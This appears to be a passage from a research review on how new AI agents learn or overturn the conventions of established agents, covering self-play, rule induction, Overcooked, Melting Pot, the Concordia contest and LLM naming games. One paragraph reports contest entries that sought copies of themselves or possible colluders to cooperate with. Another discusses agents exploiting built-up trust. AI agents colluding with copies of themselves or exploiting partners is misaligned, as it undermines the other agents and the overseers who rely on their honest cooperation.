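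In a traffic game, ten agents drive around a grid, each with a limited view of the others. An agent earns 1 point for each destination it reaches and loses 5 for a collision with another agent. In 20 separate runs of ordinary self-play, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. An agent from one kind of group did badly when placed with nine agents from the other kind. With just 20 records, two for each incumbent, augmented self-play produced newcomers that drove on the same side as the incumbents. Agents that only imitated the records did poorly, because 20 examples are too few to teach an agent to drive.

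A few records are enough because the method assumes that the incumbents are already playing an equilibrium. Self-play narrows the possibilities to conventions that work, and the records are needed only to identify the right one. This resembles type inference, except that the list of types comes from the game itself. Lerer and Peysakhovich note that in a simple game one could compute every equilibrium and choose the one that best fits the records. The units example has only two equilibria, so a single log entry in cents would show which one the incumbents use.

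A related theorem covers games in which a convention never becomes less attractive to follow as a partner moves closer to it. In these games, starting learning from the recorded actions never reduces the range of starting points that lead to the incumbents' convention, and some records enlarge it.

In a second experiment, a listener had to go to one of three landmarks, and a speaker that saw which one was the goal sent it a symbol. The speaker had 20 symbols, so there were 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible codes with a different symbol for each landmark. Newcomers in the speaker's role could learn the code by imitation alone, since they only had to match three goals to three symbols. Newcomers in the listener's role also had to learn to move, and imitation failed badly for them, while augmented self-play worked.

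The method can even lead a newcomer to a convention it would not find by itself. In a stag hunt on a grid, two agents earn 5 points each if they step on the stag together, and an agent earns 1 point for each plant it collects alone. Pairs trained by ordinary self-play never learned to hunt together, because hunting is not worthwhile while the partner is still learning. The researchers had to change the payoffs to produce incumbents that hunted. Given a moderate number of records from these incumbents, newcomers training under the original payoffs often learned to hunt too, and on average they earned more than pairs that trained together without records.

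The newcomer did all of this learning before it joined. In the traffic game, this took 800,000 simulated episodes, so the developer needs a good simulator as well as the records. The method could also mislead a newcomer if the incumbents have not settled on an equilibrium. For example, if half of them write amounts in cents and half in dollars, the records won't show which unit to use.

### Inferring unwritten rules

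Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built newcomers that learn the incumbents' rules while living among them. Each newcomer assumes that most agents follow the same rules while pursuing their own interests, and looks for behaviour that self-interest does not explain.

If an agent beside some apples would take them 80% of the time without a rule against it and 10% of the time with one, then leaving them alone is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 times as likely under the rule. A newcomer that starts with a 10% belief in the rule and sees three agents each leave the apples once raises its belief to 91%. If it treated each agent's habits as separate, it would have only one observation of each, and its belief about each agent would rise to just 33%. The newcomer therefore learns faster by assuming that the agents share rules.

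In the experiment, three experienced agents gathered apples in a simulated world where a polluted river slows the apples' growth. They followed five rules, including a ban on taking apples from another agent's territory and a duty for cleaners to clean the river. The newcomer considered 68 possible rules. After 300 steps, it had accepted 83% of the real ones on average, whereas methods that learn by trial and error may need millions of steps. But on average only 32% of the rules it accepted were real, which works out to about four real rules out of 13 accepted.

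Some of the false rules came from coincidence. The experienced agents cleaned the river so regularly that it never became very dirty, and the newcomer concluded that moving about was forbidden when pollution exceeded 55%. Others overlapped with real rules, because the program evaluated each rule separately, without accounting for evidence that another rule already explained. The newcomer also failed to learn a real rule, that farmers must pay cleaners in apples. Farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed, and after 300 steps the newcomer gave the rule a probability of only 0.4.

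A newcomer that follows too many rules may still fit in, but it will pass up opportunities that the incumbents take. If the incumbents are learning from it, its mistakes could also become conventions. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan saw a similar process when they put three novices together with no experienced agents. The novices converged on shared rules, many of which served no purpose.

They also simulated gradual turnover. Six agents lived for a fixed time, and a novice with the same role replaced each one that died. The ban on taking too many apples survived three generations even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the duties died out even when agents lived for 600 steps. A novice could learn the ban from all five other agents, while a novice cleaner had only one other cleaner to learn from. Every ten steps, the agents also reconsidered which rules to follow, so they often abandoned long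 tasks halfway through, which left novices even less to observe.

If this applies to deployed teams, replacing agents one at a time threatens the division of work more than it threatens shared prohibitions. In the refund team, only one agent writes to customers, and it does so without being instructed to. When that agent is replaced, the new one has nobody to copy. The camper who replaced Morgan could work out his direction from the gap the others left, but it is harder for a new agent to notice that nobody is writing to customers.

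### How well current systems adapt

PLASTIC and the rule-learning agent depend on inference procedures their designers wrote. Developers using a newer approach, in-context reinforcement learning, try to train a general ability to adapt. They train a neural network on long records of play, such as those of agents improving with practice. They hope the network will then improve with a new partner by reading the history of their games together, without any change to its weights.

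*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Overcooked V2, the cooking game in which Chirra and colleagues' coding agents did well with strangers. The researchers trained networks on about 150 million steps of play with 80 trained teammates, then paired the networks with hand-written programs that behave quite differently from those teammates. The table gives average scores for three methods and for an agent that acts at random.

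| | Algorithm Distillation | Decision-Pretrained Transformer | AMAGO, trained offline | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New teammates, familiar kitchens** | 8.1 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| **New teammates, new kitchens** | 2.6 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 8.0 |

A random agent can score 7.4 only because some teammates can cook and deliver alone. With the most capable teammates, the random agent and the first two networks all scored between 35 and 40 in four of the six familiar kitchens. The averages therefore partly measure whether the newcomer stays out of the way. With the least independent teammates in one kitchen, the random agent scored 0, while Algorithm Distillation scored −18.0 and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer −23.4. These two newcomers lowered the team's score by helping to deliver the wrong dishes.

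The more telling result is that the networks' scores stayed flat over 100 games with the same partner. Larger networks and longer histories raised some scores but did not produce steady improvement. Learning about a partner during a game of Overcooked V2 is possible, since some of the coding agents' programs did it. The networks were also far smaller than commercial language models, and training on other games or partners might have produced better results.

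Language models can also adapt by talking to their partner. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models on small mazes. Two agents each saw a map with about half the squares hidden and had to agree on every move. Their score was the share of the distance to the goal they covered. To separate collaboration from maze-solving, the researchers also gave both half-maps to a single model. Most models could solve at least part of the maze this way, but nearly all did worse when paired with a copy of themselves.

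One pair of agents, both running Grok 3, failed because they ordered coordinates differently. The first gave positions as row and then column, without saying so, and the second read them as column and then row. Neither noticed the problem at first because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are the same in both systems. Agents can therefore use different conventions even when they run the same model.

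The odds of a conflict were about 40% lower between copies of the same model than between different models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini each did better paired with a copy of itself than with the other.

It also mattered who spoke first. When OpenAI's o3 opened the conversation with the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, the pair scored 0.77 on average, compared with 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini opened it. When it went first, o3 set out a coordinate system and asked for the missing information, but when it went second, it partly copied its partner's looser style. Because only the order changed, the comparison isolates an effect of coming second, although the habits had been established by only one message.

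Davidson and colleagues also swapped models partway through. A single opening message from o3 substantially improved the results of two weak models that then carried on without it. When o3 instead replaced one of two weak models mid-conversation, it helped less the later it joined. The researchers suggest that o3 adopted the style it found. But the weak models might also have made mistakes that took time to undo, and fewer turns remained, so the experiment does not show how much of the reduced benefit was due to the established style.

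The newest models in the study date from 2025, so the gap may have narrowed since. Chirra and colleagues tested newer models, but those models wrote programs in advance instead of talking to their partners, so the results don't show whether it has.

### Incumbents that change or take advantage

Most of these experiments keep the incumbents' behavior fixed. Jing and colleagues do this to ensure that any improvement comes from the newcomer. Outside the laboratory, incumbents may respond to a newcomer, which can sometimes use this to lead them. Mirsky and colleagues describe research in which teammates always choose the best response to what they have seen, so the newcomer can steer them to a better joint strategy. Suppose a single incumbent writes in whichever unit its partner used last, and a match earns 1 on cents or 1.5 on dollars. A newcomer that insists on dollars loses 1 at the first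 meeting and gains 0.5 at each later one, so it has a net gain from the fourth meeting. Insisting on dollars fails among nine incumbents that each use one unit with everybody, because each incumbent still has eight other partners that write cents.

The assumption of shared goals is riskier, because an agent built on it has no reason to look for exploitation. Suppose the two types in the football example are instead incumbents that keep 90% and 30% of their promises. A newcomer that starts with even odds sees an incumbent keep 45 promises out of 50 and becomes almost certain that it is reliable. If the incumbent then starts to keep only 30%, the newcomer needs on average about 38 more promises, some 27 of them broken, before it again considers the two types equally likely. An incumbent could build up trust in this way on purpose, but an ordinary software update could cause the same drop in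 reliability. The newcomer would notice sooner if it gave less weight to old observations, but it would then be less sure of partners that had not changed.

A different weakness of the rule-learning newcomer is that it might obey harmful rules. Its designers built in a penalty for breaking any rule it believes is in force, which is useful when the rules benefit everyone. But if the incumbents' custom were that new agents hand over half their apples, it might learn and obey that rule just as readily. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan acknowledge that some norms are harmful and that people, unlike their agents, also decide when a norm is worth following.

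These tests also don't let the incumbents refuse to work with the newcomer, because the tester places it in their team. A high score therefore shows that an agent can be useful once it is on a team, but a new agent in a real marketplace may first have to persuade somebody to deal with it.

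## Experiments: training and testing in populations

PLASTIC learns from teammates it has met before, but a new agent may have no earlier teammates to learn from. In population-based training, the developer first trains a pool of varied partners, then trains the new agent to do as well as it can with the whole pool, hoping that its real partners will resemble some of them.

### A pool of practice partners

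*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) introduced a simplified version of the video game Overcooked as a test of cooperation. Agents trained without human data did very well when paired with copies of themselves but far worse with a program that imitated human players. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse, McKee and colleagues proposed Fictitious Co-Play as a remedy.

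They trained 32 agents by self-play from different random starting points, so that the agents could settle on different conventions, such as which side to take when two cooks meet head-on. They saved three versions of each agent: one before any training, one when it had reached half its final reward, and one at the end. They then froze these 96 partners and trained a new agent to maximise

(1/96) × Σ *J*(*π*, *π*ₖ)

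where *π*ₖ is the *k*th partner and *J* is again the average reward of a pair. The resulting policy is called a best response to the pool. Since the partners no longer learn, the new agent has to do all the adapting.

The early versions stand in for less skilled partners, because a half-trained agent makes mistakes that a fully trained one does not. They require no extra training, since every agent passes through these stages. The table shows the average number of soups a pair delivered when the test partners came from outside the pool.

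| Test partner | All three versions in the pool | Finished versions only | Finished versions only, with varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Program imitating people** | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| **Self-play agents of varied skill** | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| **Untrained agents** | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

An agent that had practised only with fully trained partners delivered almost nothing when its partner didn't help. Practising with early versions of partners may therefore help partly because the new agent learns to do more of the work itself, which is different from learning a partner's habits.

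Strouse and colleagues also asked 114 people to play 20 one-minute games each with a mixture of agents. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered the most soups, and people preferred it to the others. In kitchens with two pots, it used both about equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one. This was a leading result in 2021, but the method has since scored only 6 in the Overcooked V2 kitchen where Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 172.

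### Partners the pool leaves out

A developer usually cannot tell whether the practice partners resemble the incumbents the agent will meet. Suppose the incumbents use one of the 120 colour codes possible in Hanabi, and each of 32 practice partners has picked a code at random. The chance that at least one partner uses the incumbents' code is 1 − (119/120)³², or about 23%. Practice with many codes might still teach the agent to work out which one its partner is using, but the training does not guarantee this. Strouse and colleagues acknowledged that complex games might need an unrealistically large pool of partners, and that researchers' biases could affect which ones they include.

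Later methods deliberately widen the pool of training partners. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trains partners to score badly with one another, so that each has to find a different convention. In its study with people, the resulting agent did better than an expert human partner. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) trains a model to generate new partners and adjusts it with a small amount of data from human games.

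An alternative is to imitate the real partners, but imitations can be incomplete. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared people's movements in three kitchens with those of programs trained to imitate people, and found that the programs did not cover everything people did. A good score with such a program is therefore weak evidence that an agent will do well with people. However, variety among training partners can make up for some lack of resemblance to people. The Fictitious Co-Play agent did better with the human imitator than an agent that had trained with a similar imitator.

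A developer whose agent will work among other AI agents could put current commercial models in the pool. That would probably cover more of the established agents it is likely to meet than self-play agents would, but the pool would need updating whenever a supplier released a new model.

### Choosing a response to each partner

A larger pool of partners helps only if the agent can use what it learns from them. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, argue that a single best-response policy tends to become a generalist that treats all partners alike. They illustrate this with a small 16-round game. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and shows Bob one of four letters. Bob can guess the number, earning 1 if he is right and losing 1 if he is wrong, or decline and earn 0. He then learns the number.

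There are 24 ways to match four letters to four numbers, and Bob doesn't know which one Alice uses. He could decline the first time he sees each of three letters, guess whenever one of them comes up again, and work out the fourth by elimination. This would earn about 13 points with any consistent Alice, so a single policy can in principle handle every code. In the experiment, however, a single trained Bob fell behind as the pool of Alices grew, while a Bob that chose among specialists continued to adapt well.

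Their method for Overcooked works as follows.

1. The program trains ten pairs of partners, giving each agent small random rewards for events such as picking up a plate, so that they develop different styles.
2. It swaps members between pairs and measures how well the mixed pairs do. The similarity of two pairs is the total score of the two mixed pairs divided by the total score of the two original ones. If the original pairs score 200 and 160 and the mixed pairs score 100 and 80, the similarity is 180/360, or 0.5.
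3. It groups similar pairs into clusters and trains one specialist to work with each cluster.
4. For each cluster, it trains a network to predict a partner's next task, such as putting an onion in a particular pot. It also trains a general network on all the clusters.
5. During a game, it finds the cluster whose predictions have been closest to the general network's so far, and uses the specialist for that cluster.

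Ni and colleagues tested this agent with ten new partners in seven kitchens. It matched or beat a single best response in six kitchens when agents could see everything and in all seven when their view was limited. They also varied the pool size from 5 to 75 agents in the hardest kitchen. Both methods improved as the pool grew, but the method with specialists improved more.

The new partners were trained the same way as the pool, including the random rewards. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can make better use of a varied pool, but it does not test the agent with incumbents unlike those in the pool. The agent also generally did better when it used its whole record of a partner instead of only recent moves, but these partners had fixed policies.

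### Visitors and residents

All these tests use two players, so no agent is outnumbered. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, designed a set of tests for larger groups. Their example is a company that makes self-driving cars. It does not know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or become the majority, so it needs to test them in both situations.

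Each Melting Pot test places the agents under evaluation, called the focal population, among agents they have never met, called the background population. The focal agents may train in the same simulated world beforehand, but they cannot train with the background agents or retrain during the test. In visitor mode, the background agents are in the majority, so the test measures how well newcomers cope with other agents' conventions. In resident mode, the focal agents are in the majority, so it measures whether established agents can keep cooperating when a few strangers join them.

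The main score is the average reward of the focal agents alone. In the units example, a lone dollar-writer visiting nine cents-writers scores 0, while the cents-writers score 0.89 as residents. A developer can also measure the average reward of the background agents to find out whether a newcomer harms them.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the collection to more than 50 simulated worlds and 250 tests. In one world, sixteen agents grow red, green and blue berries. Each earns a reward of 2 for eating a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. A berry ripens faster when more of the 348 plants are its colour, so everyone gains if the group grows a single colour. One visitor test places four agents that prefer red among twelve that usually plant green.

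The published ripening rule gives an estimate of what these visitors should do, assuming that all agents share the berries equally, eat them as soon as they ripen, and keep the same mixture of plants throughout the 2,000 steps of a game. A visitor then earns about 76 if every plant is green, but about 52 if the visitors turn a quarter of the plants red, because both colours ripen more slowly. An even mixture of three colours would earn it only 34. The visitors would do best if everyone grew red, at about 151 each, but with only four of them, accepting green is better than a lasting split between colours.

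This test varies which agents are in the minority, but all sixteen start at the same time, among equal numbers of red, green and blue plants. The background agents learned in training to prefer planting green, but the visitors can plant red before green has spread. An agent that joined halfway through would find most of the plants already green and would need more effort to change them.

The early results show two ways cooperative training can fail. In some worlds, agents trained to maximise the whole group's reward learned only how to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them in the tests. On average, these agents left the background population better off, so a newcomer can score low while the incumbents gain. In one cooking test, an agent that acted at random beat every trained agent because it stayed out of the way of the competent background cooks, as happened in some of Jing and colleagues'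 kitchens.

### The Concordia contest

Melting Pot's original agents learned to act from images and rewards. A 2024 contest applied Melting Pot's two modes to language models. The organisers' paper, *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025), describes entries from 25 teams. Every entry used the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and the teams wrote the code around it, including its memory and the questions it answered before acting. The agents described what they wanted to do, and a language model serving as game master decided what happened.

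The table lists the five settings and the main skills that the organisers expected each to require.

| Setting | What the agents do | Expected skills |
|---|---|---|
| **Reality Show** | Talk, then play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma | Persuasion, calculation, following conventions, discouraging antisocial behaviour |
| **Pub Coordination** | Agree with friends on a pub, though some may be closed | Coordination, persuasion, handling hidden information and social networks |
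| **Haggling** | Bargain over the price of fruit | Negotiation, calculation |
| **Labor Collective Action** | Decide each day whether to work or strike | Persuasion, calculation, discouraging antisocial behaviour |
| **State Formation** | Negotiate an alliance between two villages | Negotiation, persuasion |

The organisers rescaled the scores so that 0 was the lowest possible result in a scenario and 1 the highest. Agents averaged 0.426 over 14 new scenarios, with averages above 0.5 in several and nearly 0.9 in one. The overall average combines visitor and resident scenarios, so it does not show whether agents did better as newcomers or as incumbents.

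Agents scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower when a scenario called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The result for conventions is the most relevant to newcomers, but only Reality Show had that label, so its lower scores could come from something else about the setting. The same problem affects the result for coordination, which was a label only for Pub Coordination.

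The ranking also depended on who the other agents were. In the first phase, the entries met background agents written by the organisers. MegaMind, which chose among several "expert" personalities to counter its opponents, led with an Elo rating, based on wins and losses, of 1588. Five leading entries and a simple baseline agent then played one another, and MegaMind came last with 1433. The winner, which had been fourth in the first phase, looked for common ground while tracking its own expected profit. Other ways of combining the results put MegaMind fourth of the six, so its fall was partly due to the rating method, but all the methods gave the same top three.

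Two entries tried something like the secret handshake. Secret AIgent looked for copies of itself to cooperate with. Sherlock looked for possible colluders and changed its strategy depending on whether it found any. They finished 20th and 23rd of 26 in the first phase. These ranks also depend on everything else about the entries, so they are only weak evidence that the handshake did not work.

The model is now old and was small even then, so an average of 0.426 is weak evidence about agents built on the models of late 2026. Several teams also reported much lower scores in the final scenarios than in the practice ones, which suggests they had fitted their agents too closely to the practice scenarios. Using one model makes the contest fairer, but visitors and residents therefore differed only in the code around the model. A newly released model joining older ones could differ from them more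 than any visitor in this contest differed from the residents.

### Replacing members over time

Researchers who study how artificial agents develop languages have run experiments that vary the arrival of new agents. In *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication* (Li and Bowling, 2019), a speaker sees an object with one of eight colours and one of four shapes. It sends two symbols to a listener, which has to pick the object out of five. The symbols have no meaning at first, and both agents get a reward of 1 if the listener is right.

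A language can name the 32 objects in an orderly way, with one symbol for the colour and another for the shape. A new listener then has to learn 12 meanings instead of 32 unrelated messages. Li and Bowling measured this order by the correlation between how alike two objects are and how alike their messages are. The correlation is 1 for a perfectly orderly language and averaged 0.13 when they shuffled the messages of such a language. New listeners learned the orderly language much faster than the shuffled one.

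They then trained one speaker with 50 listeners in succession, replacing the listener with an untrained one after every 6,000 training steps. For comparison, they trained another speaker with a single listener for the same total of 300,000 steps. They repeated each experiment 1,000 times. Both speakers reached a success rate of about 97%, but the order in their languages rose to 0.59 with successive listeners and fell to 0.51 with only one. During training, the first speaker's language became easier for new listeners to learn, while the second speaker's became harder.

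The listeners were learning the convention and changing it at the same time. Each started at 20%, the success rate of random guessing, and passed 85% before it was replaced. The speaker changed too, because it had to make itself understood by one beginner after another.

This effect nearly disappeared when the speaker had ten listeners and the researchers replaced them one at a time. The measure of order stayed at about 0.56. Because the other nine listeners were experienced, each new arrival reduced the average success rate only to about 82%, so the speaker had little reason to change. When the researchers replaced all ten at once, the speaker's old messages suddenly stopped working, and the measure rose to 0.59 again.

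The speaker's training also rewarded it for varying its messages. When success fell, this reward mattered more and the speaker tried new messages. The effect did not appear when Li and Bowling halved the reward for variety, so it requires incumbents that are still learning and will try new messages.

If the same applies to deployed agents, updating many of them on the same day is more likely than updating them one at a time to make the remaining agents change. That could produce conventions that are easier for later agents to learn, but only after a period in which agents often misunderstand each other.

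Gradual replacement had more effect in *Emergence of Compositional Language with Deep Generational Transmission* (Cogswell, Lu and colleagues, 2019). The population had five agents that asked questions about an object's colour, shape and style, and five that could see the object and answered. Any questioner could be paired with any answerer. After every 25,000 rounds of training, the researchers replaced one agent of each kind with an untrained one, for eight generations.

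The agents were tested on combinations of features that had not appeared together in training, such as green and dotted. Accuracy was 13% when no agents were replaced and 46% in the best configuration with replacement. It made no consistent difference whether the agents replaced were the oldest, the least accurate or chosen at random. The improvement came from having new agents learn among others that already knew a language.

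Several differences could explain why gradual turnover worked better here. The researchers replaced a fifth of each group at a time instead of a tenth, and they replaced speakers as well as listeners. They also measured a different outcome. *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2020) found no correlation between how orderly a language was and how well its users handled new combinations, so the higher accuracy does not prove that the language became easier to learn. But the paper also found that new learners picked up orderly languages more easily, even when their networks were designed differently from those of the original agents. An orderly convention may therefore also help new agents from other suppliers.

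Both turnover experiments used small groups. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) trained populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents to communicate about images, with an average of 100,000 interactions per agent. The success rate fell only from 98.97% with 10 agents to 95.89% with 1,000. Researchers could therefore study turnover in much larger groups, where a single entrant would make even less difference to what the incumbents earn.

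The newcomers in the turnover experiments were untrained networks, so they had no language to unlearn or to spread to others. A newly released language model already has habits from its training. The established agents it joins may also run on models whose weights no longer change, in which case they can adjust to it only through their instructions, memory or shared records.

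## Experiments: conventions in groups of language models

Researchers use the naming game to study how language models form conventions without further training. In this game, agents try to choose the same word as their partner. The experiments mostly vary how many agents stick to a different word and how large the group is. Few vary when newcomers arrive.

### The naming game

*Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) describes the classic version of the game, in which each agent is a simple program with a list of words, empty at first. At each step, one agent is randomly chosen as speaker and another as listener. The speaker says a word from its list, or draws one from a common pool if the list is empty. If the listener already has that word, both agents delete all their other words. If not, the listener adds it. The lists grow at first, then pairs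 of agents agree more and more often, and finally the whole group settles on one word quite suddenly.

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) used language models instead of the simple programs as players in their game.

1. The program picks two of 24 agents at random.
2. It gives each agent the rules and a record of that agent's last five meetings, with both players' choices and the points earned. It doesn't say who the partner is.
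3. Both agents choose one of ten letters at the same time, from a list in random order.
4. If the letters match, each agent gains 100 points. If not, each loses 50. The program adds the meeting to both records and drops the oldest one.

The payoffs favour no letter over another, so an agent should pick the one it thinks its partner is most likely to choose. The instructions describe a two-player game and never mention a group, so no agent has a reason to seek group-wide agreement.

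Groups reached agreement anyway with all four models tested, three versions of Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Groups of up to 200 agents also settled on one letter, as did groups choosing from 26 letters. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) ran the game with twelve models. Those that reached agreement did so two to 28 times faster than the classic version, which took a median of 2,076 meetings. This is probably because a language model tends to adopt its partner's word straight after a mismatch, whereas a listener in the classic game only adds the word to its list.

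### Preferences that appear only in groups

Some letters won much more often than others, and the favourites differed between models. If the models treated all letters alike, each would win about equally often. To find out why they didn't, Ashery and colleagues studied a version with only two letters, Q and M. A Llama 3.1 agent with no memory chose M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. The agent nearly always kept its letter after a match and switched after a mismatch.

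The imbalance appeared at the third meeting, when agents chose M 56.3% of the time. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next in 84.8% of cases, but one that had played Q against M and then M against Q chose Q next in only 45.1%. A model with no preference between the letters would have produced the same figure in both cases. Because M was then more common, agents had more successful meetings with it, which led them to choose it even more often.

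A test of one agent with an empty memory would miss this preference. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) examined the preference in much larger groups. With two words and a memory of five meetings, an agent can have 1,365 different memories. For each memory, the researchers extracted each model's probability of choosing either word, then simulated agents that followed these probabilities. Smaller runs with the actual language models gave closely matching results.

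The researchers used four models and eleven pairs of words that carry social meaning, such as "her" and "his". Interaction sometimes strengthened or reversed a preference that individual agents already had, and sometimes created one where they had none. With "her" and "his", agents started nearly neutral in all four models, but groups of Qwen or Phi agents settled on "her" while groups of GPT-4o or Llama agents settled on "his".

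Group size also mattered. GPT-4o agents choosing between "African" and "White" settled on "African" with these frequencies.

| Agents in the group | 3 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Runs that settled on "African"** | 59.9% | 72.0% | 98.1% | 100% |

In a small group, a few early matches can decide the outcome before the model's preference has much effect, but in a large group these chance effects average out. Above a certain size, every run that reached agreement chose the same word, which Flint and colleagues call the strong word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Large groups of Llama agents never reached agreement on two of the word pairs, "old"/"young" and "less"/"more".

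The group's history can still matter above that size. In some cases, the mathematics for very large populations showed that the weak word was stable too. A population that already used it would keep it, even though one starting without any habits would never choose it. Flint and colleagues did not simulate growing groups, but their results suggest that a company could start with three agents that settle on the weak word by chance, add hundreds more over time, and end up with a different convention than if it had started them all together. In other cases, the weak word was unstable, and a large group that started with it would eventually stop using it.

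### Overturning a settled convention

Ashery and colleagues next asked how many committed agents it takes to overturn a convention. They filled the memories of all the ordinary agents with successful meetings using one letter, then introduced committed agents that always chose the other letter. The whole group switched if there were enough committed agents. Otherwise, the ordinary agents mostly kept the old letter and the group stayed mixed.

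A minority can win because each agent sees only a small sample of the group. In a simple model, every ordinary agent uses whichever word most of its last five partners used. If 10% of a large population is committed to a new word, only about 1% of ordinary agents will have met it in at least three of their last five meetings and be using it at any time. If 20% are committed, about 6% of ordinary agents soon meet it that often and start using it. Others then meet it more often, and it spreads until everyone has switched. The critical mass under this rule is about 16.5%. With a memory of three meetings it would be about 11%, and it approaches one half as memory gets longer.

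Language models seem to follow a rule somewhat like this one. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026) compared the choices of Gemini 2.0 Flash agents with two simple learning rules. The agents' choices fit the rule "choose what partners have recently chosen" better than the rule "choose what has earned you the most".

The simple rule gives every pair of words the same critical mass, but the measured values varied widely. In experiments with groups of people, Damon Centola and colleagues found a critical mass of about 25% in 2018. Ashery and colleagues found values from 2% with Llama 3 to 67% with Llama 2, depending on the model and on which letter was established. One Llama 3.1 group gave up its weaker letter with no committed agents. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* could estimate a critical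 mass for seven of its twelve models, and none fell in the human range, which it gives as 21% to 25%.

The two extremes are not strictly comparable. The Llama 3 group had 48 agents with a memory of three meetings, while the Llama 2 group had 24 agents with a memory of five. In the Llama 3 group, 2% was therefore a single agent, and the shorter memory may have made the group easier to tip. For most models, the researchers counted only groups that switched within a fixed time, so a smaller minority might have succeeded eventually.

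There is better evidence that the critical mass depends on which word is established. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured it in both directions for many pairs of words in *Indirect tipping*. The table shows three pairs of words for emotions, which they label with Roman numerals, in large simulated populations of one DeepSeek model.

| Pair of words | Committed share needed in the easier direction | Committed share needed in the harder direction |
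|---|---|---|
| **V and VI** | 3% | over 63% |
| **I and V** | 21% | 29% |
| **II and VIII** | none | no share is enough |

In the theory of stochastic stability, a convention is hard to leave because of its payoffs. In these experiments every match has the same payoff, so the asymmetry comes from how the model responds to what it remembers. A convention may resist some alternatives much better than others, so its survival so far is poor evidence that it would withstand a particular newcomer. *Indirect tipping* also found that committed agents can sometimes change a convention more easily through an intermediate one than directly.

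### Absorbing an entrant or giving way to it

None of these naming games added an ordinary newcomer to a settled group, but the recorded choices suggest what would happen. A Llama 3.1 agent with an empty memory, choosing between M and Q, picks M about half the time. In a group that uses M, it would average 25 points in its first meeting, while incumbents average 100 with each other. If it picked Q, it would switch to M for the next meeting with a probability of about 95%. It would therefore adapt after one or two meetings, and the convention would survive. An agent that arrives with a memory full of successful meetings elsewhere would probably take longer.

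An entrant that keeps its own convention despite repeated mismatches is more like a committed agent. A newly released model could behave almost this way if its training had given it a strong habit, such as a fixed way of writing dates, or if its system prompt required one. If a supplier's update gave six of 24 agents such a habit on the same day, they would make up 25% of the group, enough to overturn some of the conventions above but not others. If the group did switch, replacing the six agents might not bring the old convention back. *Indirect tipping* found that once enough of the others have changed, a committed minority can often leave without the group switching back.

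Applying these results to new models is an inference. The committed agents in these experiments were scripts that ignored every failure, whereas a model with a strong habit might still give it up. Each population also ran on a single model. *Indirect tipping* notes that critical masses depend on the model, so the arrival of new models could itself make a population's conventions easier to overturn.

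Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, dropped both restrictions by mixing models that were all free to adapt. In some runs, 12 agents used a larger model and 12 used a smaller one from the same family. Each model had its own label, a meaningless string of five letters, and each agent started with 20 copies of its model's label in memory. At each step, one agent said a label and another added it to its memory. The larger or more capable model's label won in 67% of runs with GPT-5 models, 81% with Claude models, 67% with Gemma 4 and 83% with Qwen 3.5. When the researchers mixed three models of similar size from different families, none clearly dominated.

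Their explanation is that larger models repeat the most common label in their memory more consistently. A smaller model says the other labels more often, and so gives way sooner. They summarise this with a version of the replicator equation, in which a label with share *x* has *wx* in place of a payoff. The number *w*, which they call assertion strength, is larger for stronger models. With two labels, the first gains ground when

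*w*₁*x* > *w*₂(1 − *x*)

The estimated strengths were 3.44 for the largest Gemma 4 model and 2.52 for the smallest. The larger model's label should therefore spread if that model makes up more than 2.52/(3.44 + 2.52), or 42%, of the group. This is close to the 40% threshold for the dollar-writers, whose advantage came from a higher payoff. A single agent running the stronger model would still adapt to a group of weaker ones. The estimate may overstate the influence of a small group of newcomers, because Minegishi and colleagues measured the strengths in groups with equal numbers of each model.

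Those groups also had no incumbents, because all the agents started at once, each with its own model's label. The experiment therefore varied capability but not order of arrival. Still, it suggests that when a company replaces about half its agents with a more capable model, the new model's habits are more likely to prevail, even if they are no better than the old ones.

### Memory and connections

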